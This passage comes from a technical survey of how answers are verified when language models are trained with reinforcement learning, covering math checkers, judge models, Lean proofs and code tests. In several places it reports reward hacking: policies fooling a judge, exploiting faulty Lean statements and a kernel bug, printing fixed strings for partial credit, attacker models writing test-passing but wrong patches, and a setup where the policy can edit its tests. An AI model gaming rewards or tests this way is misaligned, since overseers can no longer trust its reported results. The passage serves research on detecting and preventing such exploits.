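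These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and a difference of 2.3 points could partly reflect chance. Other experiments by the same team make a real benefit more likely. A hybrid with a different, specially trained judge raised the average from 58.7% to 60.6% in training on Skywork-OR1. On the science collection, where Math-Verify recognised fewer than half of the right answers, that judge raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 41.4% to 45.0%. In another run, though, the policy learned to fool a judge that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, so a hybrid is safe only if its judge is hard to fool.

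Xu and colleagues built a cheaper judge, TinyV, by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them right. It reads the question, the reference and the rollout's answer, and replies only "True" or "False". They trained two policies with the PRIME checker, with and without TinyV as a second stage:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
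|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Much of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because the PRIME checker had rejected correct answers to them. Without it, the gain is only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training questions were also ones on which the checker had made this mistake, so TinyV would have fewer errors to correct in a typical dataset.

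The scoring may have the opposite effect, because Xu and colleagues graded the three standard benchmarks with the PRIME checker, which favours a policy that has learned to write answers in the forms it accepts. The drop on AMC is one question out of 83. A second opinion seems to help most when answers are awkward to write, and to make little difference when they are short numbers.

TinyV added about 6% to the computation, far less than the 25.7% increase in time in Huang and colleagues' run. One likely reason is that their judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Training a policy with a version of TinyV that did the same took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7, and the policy performed about as well.

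### Proofs that a program can check

All these verifiers need a final answer to compare, which is why Big-Math excludes proof questions. Formal languages offer another way to check proofs. In Lean, the most widely used such language in this research, both the theorem and its proof are code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. A policy can then earn a reward of 1 for any proof the kernel accepts. The verifier needs no reference proof, and unusual arguments earn the same reward as standard ones.

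Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that Lean's kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. A person or, often, a language model has to translate the problem into Lean first, and an error in the translation can make the reward wrong in either direction.

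Some mistranslations make a statement impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. When a statement is unprovable, even a correct solution to the intended problem can't earn a reward, so every group scores 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 unprovable statements and corrected them by hand. Two small provers from 2025 had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

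Other mistranslations make a statement too easy to prove. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics questions, had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. A policy that proves such a theorem gets the full reward without doing the intended mathematics. This can also happen with research problems. Harmonic's Aristotle system resolved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

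Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with proof of a fault. Many versions share the same problems and many warnings are harmless, so these counts are not error rates. Half of the proven faults were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a policy can "prove" the theorem by citing the axiom.

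Automatic checks also miss many faults. They proved only five in the original version of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit of 367 ProofNet statements, found that 104 were mathematically false and another 100 did not match the original problem, so 56% were unfaithful.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a search command report success without a proof that had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean and a list of permitted axioms, with the strictest available settings when the verdict is a training reward.

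Translation is also the obstacle to using Lean for ordinary competition questions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested the whole path from a problem in ordinary language to a matching formal proof. Published accuracies were 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would give about 67% overall if the two were independent. The best combination they tested reached about 36%, and they traced much of the loss to mismatches between the formal and informal statements. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a verifier that translates a policy's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. The verifier's precision was 84.5%, compared with 99% for simple answer checkers in mathematics.

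## Judging free-form science answers with a language model

Many science answers are phrases, lists or quantities with units, so developers often use a judge model to compare them with the reference answer. Lean can check a proof, but no similar program can check whether "the air pressure is lower" correctly explains why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

### Why rules miss right answers in science

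On general science questions, the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, give three examples of right answers that rules rejected and their judge model accepted:

| The question asks for | Reference answer | Rollout's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A line in vector form | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |
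| Two partial pressures | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A full sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |
| The work done in pushing a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |

A rule that a newton-metre (N·m) equals a joule (J) would fix the last case, but it would also wrongly accept an answer in joules for torque, which is measured in N·m.

Rules can fairly easily check a reference answer that is a single number or expression. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, found that 60.3% of the reference answers to mathematics exam questions take this form, compared with 45.4% in a college-level collection covering 48 subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry.

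They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on increasingly large samples of exam questions. With 20,000 questions, the policy scored 26.2% on the college-level test when rules gave the reward and 30.8% when a trained judge did. With 100,000 questions, the score with the judge rose to 35.0%, while the score with rules fell to 16.9%. Part of this decline may be due to the crudeness of the rules, which tested whether the answer contained the text of the reference. A policy can satisfy that test by writing longer answers.

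This collection would still have problems with a better verifier. Su and colleagues made its questions free-form by deleting the options from multiple-choice ones. One question is about what can happen in two kinds of wheat cell under light, and its reference answer is "Production of ATP and [H]". Without the options, a rollout could give another process that also occurs there, and a judge that compares answers with the reference should still reject it.

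### From the judge's text to a reward

A judge of this kind usually receives the question, the reference answer and the rollout's final answer. Here is a prompt for the boiling question, condensed from the template that Su and colleagues used:

> Compare the last line of the solution with the reference answer. They may be in different languages. Reply YES if they match and NO if they don't. If the solution is unclear or unfinished, reply NO. Write nothing else.
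>
> Question: Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain?
>
> Last line of the solution: Because the surrounding air pressure is reduced.
>
> Reference answer: Atmospheric pressure is lower.

A program converts the judge's YES to a reward of 1 and its NO to 0. The judge receives only the last line of the policy's response, which hides the policy's reasoning from it. However, a rollout that gives the right answer and then adds a closing remark on a new line loses its reward.

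Sometimes the judge writes something other than a readable verdict, such as "Mostly", or reaches its length limit before giving one. Su and colleagues' rule gives a reward of 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for everything else, so a right answer without a readable verdict becomes a false negative.

Developers can instead exclude such a rollout from the update, which is called masking. Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes masking samples with grading problems, such as a crash in the code sandbox. The company also masked rollouts that reached the length limit, except those that had become repetitive. Masking avoids penalizing the policy for the verifier's failures, but if a judge fails mostly on complicated answers, the policy gets less training on the questions that need them.

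*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a third label, "Invalid", for truncated or repetitive answers, refusals and faulty questions, so developers can handle those cases separately from ordinary mistakes.

Ma and colleagues give a rollout −0.5 if it has no extractable answer. They also reduce the reward for an accepted answer by up to 0.5 if its length differs from the reference's. The full sentence about partial pressures in the table above, which the judge accepts, would earn 0.5 instead of 1. The length penalty discourages padding, but it brings back some of the sensitivity to wording that the judge was meant to remove.

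### Where the judge's training labels come from

The simplest judge is a prompted general-purpose model, which needs no labelled examples. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same study, reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 92.9% of 500 answers, and GPT-4o's on 93.2%. Qwen's agreement with the annotators was 94.2% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics but 89.1% in applied sciences, which include medicine and agronomy. The reference answers averaged about four words, so these figures may not hold for longer answers.

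Such a large model is expensive to run on millions of rollouts, and a smaller one may judge less well. In the 2025 version, a policy reached 62.7% in mathematics with the 72B model as its judge and 58.8% with a 7B model from the same family. Several groups have therefore trained small judges to imitate large ones. Besides Ma, Su and Liu and their colleagues, these include the developers of *xVerify* (2025), whose smallest judge has only 0.5 billion parameters:

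| Judge | Answers it was trained on | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier (Ma and colleagues) | Solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash to questions from the web | Gemini 2.0 |
| RM-7B (Su and colleagues) | 160,000 rollouts from a policy in training | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| xVerify | Long responses by reasoning models to hard questions | GPT-4o and human annotators, over several rounds |
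| CompassVerifier (Liu and colleagues) | Responses by more than 50 models | DeepSeek-V3, where its verdicts agreed under several prompts |

A judge trained on a teacher model's verdicts can learn the teacher's mistakes. For General-Verifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the candidate answers and identified which questions were too easy or too hard, while Gemini 2.0 supplied the verdicts. Ma and colleagues report that their judge agrees closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this mainly shows that it learned to reproduce its teacher's verdicts.

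RM-7B benefits from training on the kind of answers it later judges. Su and colleagues trained a policy on 40,000 questions with the 72B model as judge, saved four rollouts per question with the judge's verdicts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them to produce RM-7B. These examples include the odd formats that a policy produces during training. When both judges gave yes-or-no rewards, policies trained with RM-7B scored within a point of those trained with the 72B model.

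Liu and colleagues tried hardest to find out where the labels fail. They began with over 1.3 million responses and sorted them in three stages:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes gave a verdict without reasoning. If they agreed, the team dropped the response as too easy to teach a judge much.
2. DeepSeek-V3 judged the disputed responses under several prompts, reasoning each time. Those on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool.
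3. People labelled the rest, most of which went into a test set.

Experts then checked 5,000 labelled examples and sorted the mistakes into more than 20 types, which the team used to write further training examples. Answers are easy to mislabel when a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, because an unsimplified answer is wrong even though it is mathematically equal to the reference. The team also had DeepSeek-V3 write up to three equivalent versions of each formula and confirmed their equivalence with an algebra program. Even so, agreement between similar models, or between several prompts to one model, does not guarantee a correct label, and a mistake that all three Qwen models share never reaches the experts.

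A fine-tuned judge can do worse than a rule-based checker. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested General-Verifier on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to verify. It recognised 49.5% of the right answers with a precision of 89.3%, while the best of three rule-based checkers recognised 68.4% with a precision of 100%.

Besides the small language model described in the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report*, Tencent has trained classifiers as judges for its Yuanbao search agent, which is described in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*. A classifier outputs a probability p that two answers are equivalent, and training minimises −log p for pairs labelled equivalent and −log(1 − p) for the others. Because it writes no text, its output needs no parsing, but it also gives no explanation to inspect. Tencent's descriptions of the judges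 don't state who labelled the training data for either design.

### Direct verdicts and reasoned ones

A judge that writes text can give its verdict immediately or reason first. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) compared these approaches for judges that had no reference answer. Reasoning helped, especially with a majority vote over several attempts. When a reasoning judge with 9 billion parameters selected among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The case for reasoning is weaker when the judge has a reference, because it only has to compare two answers instead of finding mistakes in the solution.

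ByteDance Seed built both types. Seed-Verifier applies principles written by people and returns YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier first reasons about how the two answers differ, and the team trained it with reinforcement learning alongside mathematics problems, treating each verdict as an answer that could be checked. Their accuracies were:

| Judge | Training examples | 456 human-labelled cases |
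|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% |

On the human-labelled cases, Seed-Verifier made 79 errors and the other judge made 3. But the team picked these cases because Seed-Verifier was unstable on them. For example, it sometimes accepted 524288 as equal to 2¹⁹ and sometimes rejected it, so two rollouts with the same answer could earn different rewards. Its error rate on these cases is therefore higher than usual, and the two judges were much closer on the training examples.

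Meituan compared three verifiers on a human-labelled test set that it did not describe as selected in this way. Rules were right in 80.9% of cases, a judge without reasoning in 94.0% and a judge with reasoning in 98.8%. Replacing the rules with a model added 13.1 points, and reasoning added another 4.8.

These accuracies count false positives and false negatives together, but the difference between the two is important on hard questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts are right and the judge is 98.8% accurate, so it makes 12 errors. If all 12 are false positives, 12 of the 62 rewards (19%) go to wrong answers, whereas if all 12 are false negatives, none do.

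ByteDance Seed acknowledges that reasoning uses a lot of GPU time but considers the accuracy worth it. In mathematics, however, a reasoning version of Xu and colleagues' judge nearly tripled training time, and the policy performed about as well as with the non-reasoning version. Su and colleagues consider it an open question whether judges need to reason. They tried to teach a judge to reason through reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to copy, and it did worse than one that had only learned to imitate verdicts. Reasoning is probably most useful for long expressions and unit conversions, and least useful for four-word phrases. Meituan points out that reasoning also lets developers read why the judge went wrong and correct it.

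### The judge's confidence as a soft score

A yes-or-no verdict discards how sure the judge was. Su and colleagues keep that information by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to its two possible verdicts:

r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

Suppose a rollout answers the boiling question with "the air is thinner". If the judge gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the judge gives both verdicts zero probability, the reward is 0.

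They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the college-level collection with GRPO and with two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The untrained model scored 15.0%, and the trained ones scored:

| Algorithm | Rules | RM-7B, yes or no | RM-7B, soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

The soft score did best with all three algorithms, but there are two reasons for caution. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the test and labelled RM-7B's training data, so a policy that had learned which wrong answers this model tends to accept would get a higher score. The soft-score policy trained with RLOO also beat the rule-based one by 3.7 points on the collection itself, but on outside benchmarks by only 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general reasoning.

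The advantage of soft scores over yes-or-no verdicts is also less consistent than the 2026 paper suggests. The 2025 version includes a fourth algorithm, REINFORCE++. With this algorithm, soft scores made no difference for RM-7B and lowered the result from 30.3% to 28.8% for the 72B judge. In school mathematics, soft scores brought no clear gain with any algorithm. One reason may be that the judge's scores there are usually close to 0 or 1, so they differ little from yes-or-no verdicts. In a sample of 3,000 rewards from the MATH dataset, only about 9% were between 0.1 and 0.9.

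Soft scores depend on how a judge expresses its confidence, which can be a problem for models not trained as judges. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy reached 27.1% under GRPO but only 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO. Su and colleagues suggest that small models assign too low a probability to right answers. GRPO may be less affected because it divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. If a judge gives every right answer 0.10 and every wrong one 0.01, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would with 1 and 0. But low scores alone should slow learning rather than push the policy below its starting point, so something else may also have gone wrong.

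Because of the same division, a tiny difference in soft scores can strongly reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0.01 and the last one 0.03. The last rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer. With yes-or-no verdicts, this group would produce no update.

### Adding a reward model to the rules

Tao and colleagues also wanted to learn from groups in which every rollout gets the same verdict, but they kept a rule-based checker to decide which rollouts are accepted. Their method, HERO, adds scores from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that grades mathematical solutions on a continuous scale (often called a dense reward) without seeing the reference. HERO rescales these scores separately for accepted and rejected rollouts, so a rejected rollout can't score above an accepted one. In the narrower of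 its two settings, rejected rollouts get between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics questions that rules could verify easily and, separately, on 2,000 that they could not. Each column below gives the average accuracy on tests that are easy or hard to verify:

| Reward | Easy training, easy tests | Easy training, hard tests | Hard training, easy tests | Hard training, hard tests |
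|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| General-Verifier | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a prompt | 58.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO scored highest in every comparison, but after training on the hard set, where answers most resemble free-form science, it beat the best judge by only 1.2 to 2.0 points. Tao and colleagues built that set from questions for which a generated solution failed the rule-based check. Wrong solutions also fail this check, so some of the questions may be hard to solve but easy to verify, which makes the results hard to interpret. The researchers ran no experiments in science.

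The separation into two ranges seems to matter more than the additional score. When Tao and colleagues took a weighted sum of the two rewards, accuracy on the easy tests was 55.9% to 58.7%, no real improvement over rules alone. Using the reward model without rules was riskier. On hard-to-verify questions, its scores kept rising while the policy's accuracy on a mathematics test fell almost to zero.

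HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a question by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues credit this weight with a gain of 1.2 points on the easy tests and 3.8 points on one of the hard ones. But in GRPO as described earlier, dividing by σ would cancel a weight applied to the whole group, so either the software leaves out that division or the gain is due to chance.

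HERO reduces the harm from the rules' false negatives but doesn't eliminate it. In a group with one accepted rollout, six wrong ones and one right answer that the rules reject, rules alone give the rejected right answer an advantage of −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. With HERO, its advantage is about −0.11 if the reward model gives it the highest score among the rejected rollouts and gives all six wrong ones the lowest. Training still pushes the policy away from the right answer, but less strongly. If every rollout in a group is wrong, HERO rewards the one the reward model scores highest, so it shares the weakness of soft scores.

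### Scoring the reference with the policy itself

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes the judge because a judge takes up memory during training, has to be strong enough for the task, and can be fooled. Its method, VeriFree, trains the policy to assign a higher probability to the reference answer after its own reasoning. The paper reports that VeriFree used less computation than training with a judge and matched or beat it on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA, three tests of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

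Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, use a closely related reward and place an earlier method called RLPR in the same family. For each rollout, they keep the reasoning, replace the answer in the box with the reference, and let the policy calculate how probable that reference is:

r = log π(reference | question, reasoning)

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole reference, token by token. The intuition is that good reasoning should make the right answer easy to predict. The policy should assign a higher probability to "Atmospheric pressure is lower" after reasoning that explains why pressure affects boiling than after reasoning about how cold mountains are.

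GeneralThinker adds a second step that distributes credit within a rollout. It gives more weight to reasoning tokens that become more probable when the prompt already contains the answer, with limits that prevent this from turning a reward into a penalty. Piao and Park compared the variants on small Qwen models, using the same training questions for each:

| Benchmarks | Before training | Exact match | Likelihood | GeneralThinker |
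|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science (7 tests) | 28.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (4 tests) | 31.2% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 37.0% |

The likelihood reward alone helped on the general tests but made no difference to the average in mathematics and science. More than half of GeneralThinker's lead in that average comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, on which it scored 30% against 20% for the likelihood reward. The yes-or-no reward in this comparison came from matching answers exactly, so the experiment can't show whether likelihood is better than a good judge.

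Rewarding the reference answer's likelihood avoids a judge's wrong verdicts but introduces other errors. The likelihood depends on the reference's wording, so sound reasoning that leads naturally to "4.9 N·m" may make "4.9 J" less probable than reasoning that happens to use joules. The reference's length matters less, because GRPO compares rollouts for the same question and a long reference lowers all their scores. The logarithm also magnifies differences among poor attempts, since raising the reference's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

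Piao and Park's likelihood score differs most from a binary outcome reward in that it ignores the answer the policy gave. A rollout that reasons well but gives the wrong final answer can still score highly. So can one that lists several candidate answers in its reasoning, because the reference answer is easier to predict once it has appeared in the text.

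## Checking code by running it

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a code question usually comes with tests instead of a single reference answer. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. An execution-based check runs the policy's program on those inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. It doesn't have to interpret wording as a science judge does, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the tests.

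### From a program to a reward

Suppose a question asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The verifier then works through these steps:

1. It extracts the code from the rollout and loads it into a sandbox.
2. It runs the function on each test input. Most tests stay hidden from the policy, which could otherwise write a program that only returns the listed answers.
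3. It compares each output with the expected one.
4. It stops any program that exceeds the time or memory limit and counts that test as failed.
5. It gives a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

An exact comparison is enough when the output is a whole number. Decimals need a tolerance, and Cheng and colleagues also allow for small differences in the formatting of printed output. Some questions have several right outputs. If the task is to find two numbers in the list 1, 4, 6, 9 that add to 10, both "1, 9" and "4, 6" are right. A checker script handles such questions by testing whether the output meets the conditions. These scripts can have bugs, and one that checks only the sum would accept "5, 5" even though 5 is not in the list.

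ByteDance Seed keeps a programming problem only if it has a clear description, tests and a checker script. During training, it runs programs in its own sandbox because submitting each one to the official contest site, which would give the most accurate verdicts, isn't feasible. The sandbox's verdicts correlate strongly with the official ones.

Time and memory limits are often part of the problem, as in the contest problems used for Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*. They also keep an endless loop from stalling the training run. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the developers of DeepCoder, an open 14B model, ran each program on the problem's 15 most challenging tests, judged by input length, and allowed 6 to 12 seconds. Choosing tests by length favours those that expose slow programs, but it could leave out a short input that exposes a logical mistake.

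Ray tested some of these precautions on 100 wrong toy programs. A verifier that ran only the visible tests and accepted the right answer as printed text passed 55 of them. Requiring the function to return the answer cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. As with Ray's mathematics tests, these counts are not error rates for real rollouts.

Developers must check the tests too. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained DeepCoder, found flawed or missing tests in several public collections and kept only problems whose official solution passes every test. Cheng and colleagues likewise dropped problems whose reference code failed. This filter removes problems whose tests reject the official solution, but it keeps those whose tests are too weak to reject wrong code.

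### A wrong program that passes three tests

A policy might solve the example by sorting the list and returning the second value from the end. That fails when the largest value appears twice:

| Test input | Right answer | Program's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| 9, 5 | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| 4, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | Pass |
| 7, 7, 3 | 3 | 7 | Fail |

The incorrect program passes the first three tests, so with only those tests it would be a false positive and earn the full reward. It fails the fourth test, which reduces its reward to 0. If the reward were the share of tests passed, the program would earn 0.75.

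Partial credit can change which programs GRPO reinforces. Suppose that one of eight rollouts is right, four use the faulty sorting method and three crash on every test:

| Rollouts | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right program | 4 of 4 | +2.65 | +1.26 |
| 4 sorting programs | 3 of 4 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| 3 crashing programs | 0 of 4 | −0.38 | −1.26 |

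Only the correct program has a positive advantage under all-or-nothing rewards. Partial credit also gives the four sorting programs positive advantages, which add up to twice that of the correct program.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Developers choose all-or-nothing rewards mainly to avoid giving credit to wrong programs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the DeepCoder team wanted to keep the model from learning tricks such as printing memorised answers to public tests.

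*Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4B Qwen model to write Lua programs and gave a reward of 0.2 to code that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The model began to write "draft" programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The partial reward rose faster than the reward from full solutions, and the trained models scored lower than the comparison model.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for partial credit because all-or-nothing rewards are sparse. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct program and so produce no update, even if one program would have passed with a single line changed.

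Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether partial credit solves this problem. They trained three models for 768 steps on 3,521 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. The table gives the average chance, in percent, that one attempt, or at least one of 16, passes every test on new problems:

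| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main GRPO run, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage faded. With 16 attempts, it did worse in all four comparisons. It didn't help solve the hard problems either. In that same setting, the two rewards led to the same result on 97% of the training problems, and both models failed on the same 774 problems.

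The extra information was available, since 47% of rollouts in groups with differing rewards had passed some but not all of their tests. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. A brute-force program may pass many small tests even though its method can never handle large ones, while a program with the right method and one small mistake may fail nearly all of them. When no program in a group is fully right, the updates from these partial successes point in different directions and largely cancel out.

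Giving harder tests more weight, or switching to all-or-nothing rewards after a third of the training, brought no clear improvement. *RefineRL* (2026) proposes squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, which lowers the sorting program's reward from 0.75 to 0.56, but each sorting program in the group above would still get an advantage of +0.45. Choosing problems that the policy can sometimes solve therefore seems a better way to handle sparse rewards than rewarding partial success.

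### How often tests are wrong

Weak tests let wrong programs earn even an all-or-nothing reward. HumanEval was an early example. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the largest drops in measured success rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

HumanEval's tasks are single functions, while in SWE-bench Verified a model has to write a patch that fixes a reported issue in a real software project. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked an attacker model to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the issue. The attacker saw the relevant tests and, in most runs, the start of the reference fix.

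Passing the tests did not prove that an attack had worked, because the attacker sometimes wrote a genuine fix. Rajan therefore ran each passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs and counted a task as hackable only if their behaviour differed:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
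| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One patch changed a setting only for the exact file names used in the test. The last column is the safer estimate of wrong patches, because a patch that differs elsewhere may be a valid alternative. The rates also depend on the attacker, so a test suite that looks reliable against one model may not be reliable against a stronger one.

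These figures measure what can pass the tests when a model tries to cheat. To see what passes in practice, Rajan checked patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding agent. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. In other model reviews, the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled the cases. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set, and a similar method gave 2.3% for a third.

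Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an audit by OpenAI in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Adding more tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the known attacks, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some had a wrong import path, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behavior. Adding these tests without checking them would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

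A judge model was little help in sorting good tests from bad. Rajan could check 61 of its predictions that a new test would block an attack by running the code, and 31 were right. In the first version of the repair process, the judge classed seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but only one was. Running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch is a much safer check. With this check, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set.

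### What leaky tests do to training

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether weak tests damage the policy. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the success criterion before collecting the data. The training questions were 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard collection with about three tests per task. An extended version of MBPP adds about 105 more tests per task.

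Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps, using the original tests in one set of runs and the additional tests in the other. Each set had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang then used the additional tests to score all the models on 292 new tasks.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance.

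Some of the extra reward was deserved, because the additional tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that 47.6% were really wrong. Most of the others failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a different convention or a time limit.

Several things help explain why the wrong rewards did so little harm:

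- **The mistakes were already there.** The untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong program. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely moved during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%.
- **Right programs usually earned the same reward.** If a right and a wrong program in a group both pass, they get equal advantages, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. In only 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program did all the passing programs fail the additional tests.
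- **There was no general trick to learn.** On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Each mistake also paid off only on its own task, so repeating it elsewhere would bring no reward.

Unlike a randomly flipped verdict, a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the policy could eventually settle on that program. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no increase in wrong programs that passed the tests, though the experiment could have missed a modest rise in one of the models.

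The result may not carry over to larger models or longer tasks. Training raised accuracy on the new MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for the leak to reduce. Results also varied too much between seeds to reliably detect a loss of less than 1.5 points.

Zhang's method for finding the leaks is useful in any case. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. These counts closely predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the leaks.

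### When the policy can alter the evaluator

If the policy can change the test itself, however, the same action earns the reward on every question. Training then keeps reinforcing that action, which makes this a clear case of an exploitable error.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which the policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy can edit both the problem file and the test file. A separate check that does not affect the reward records whether the policy solved the original puzzle.

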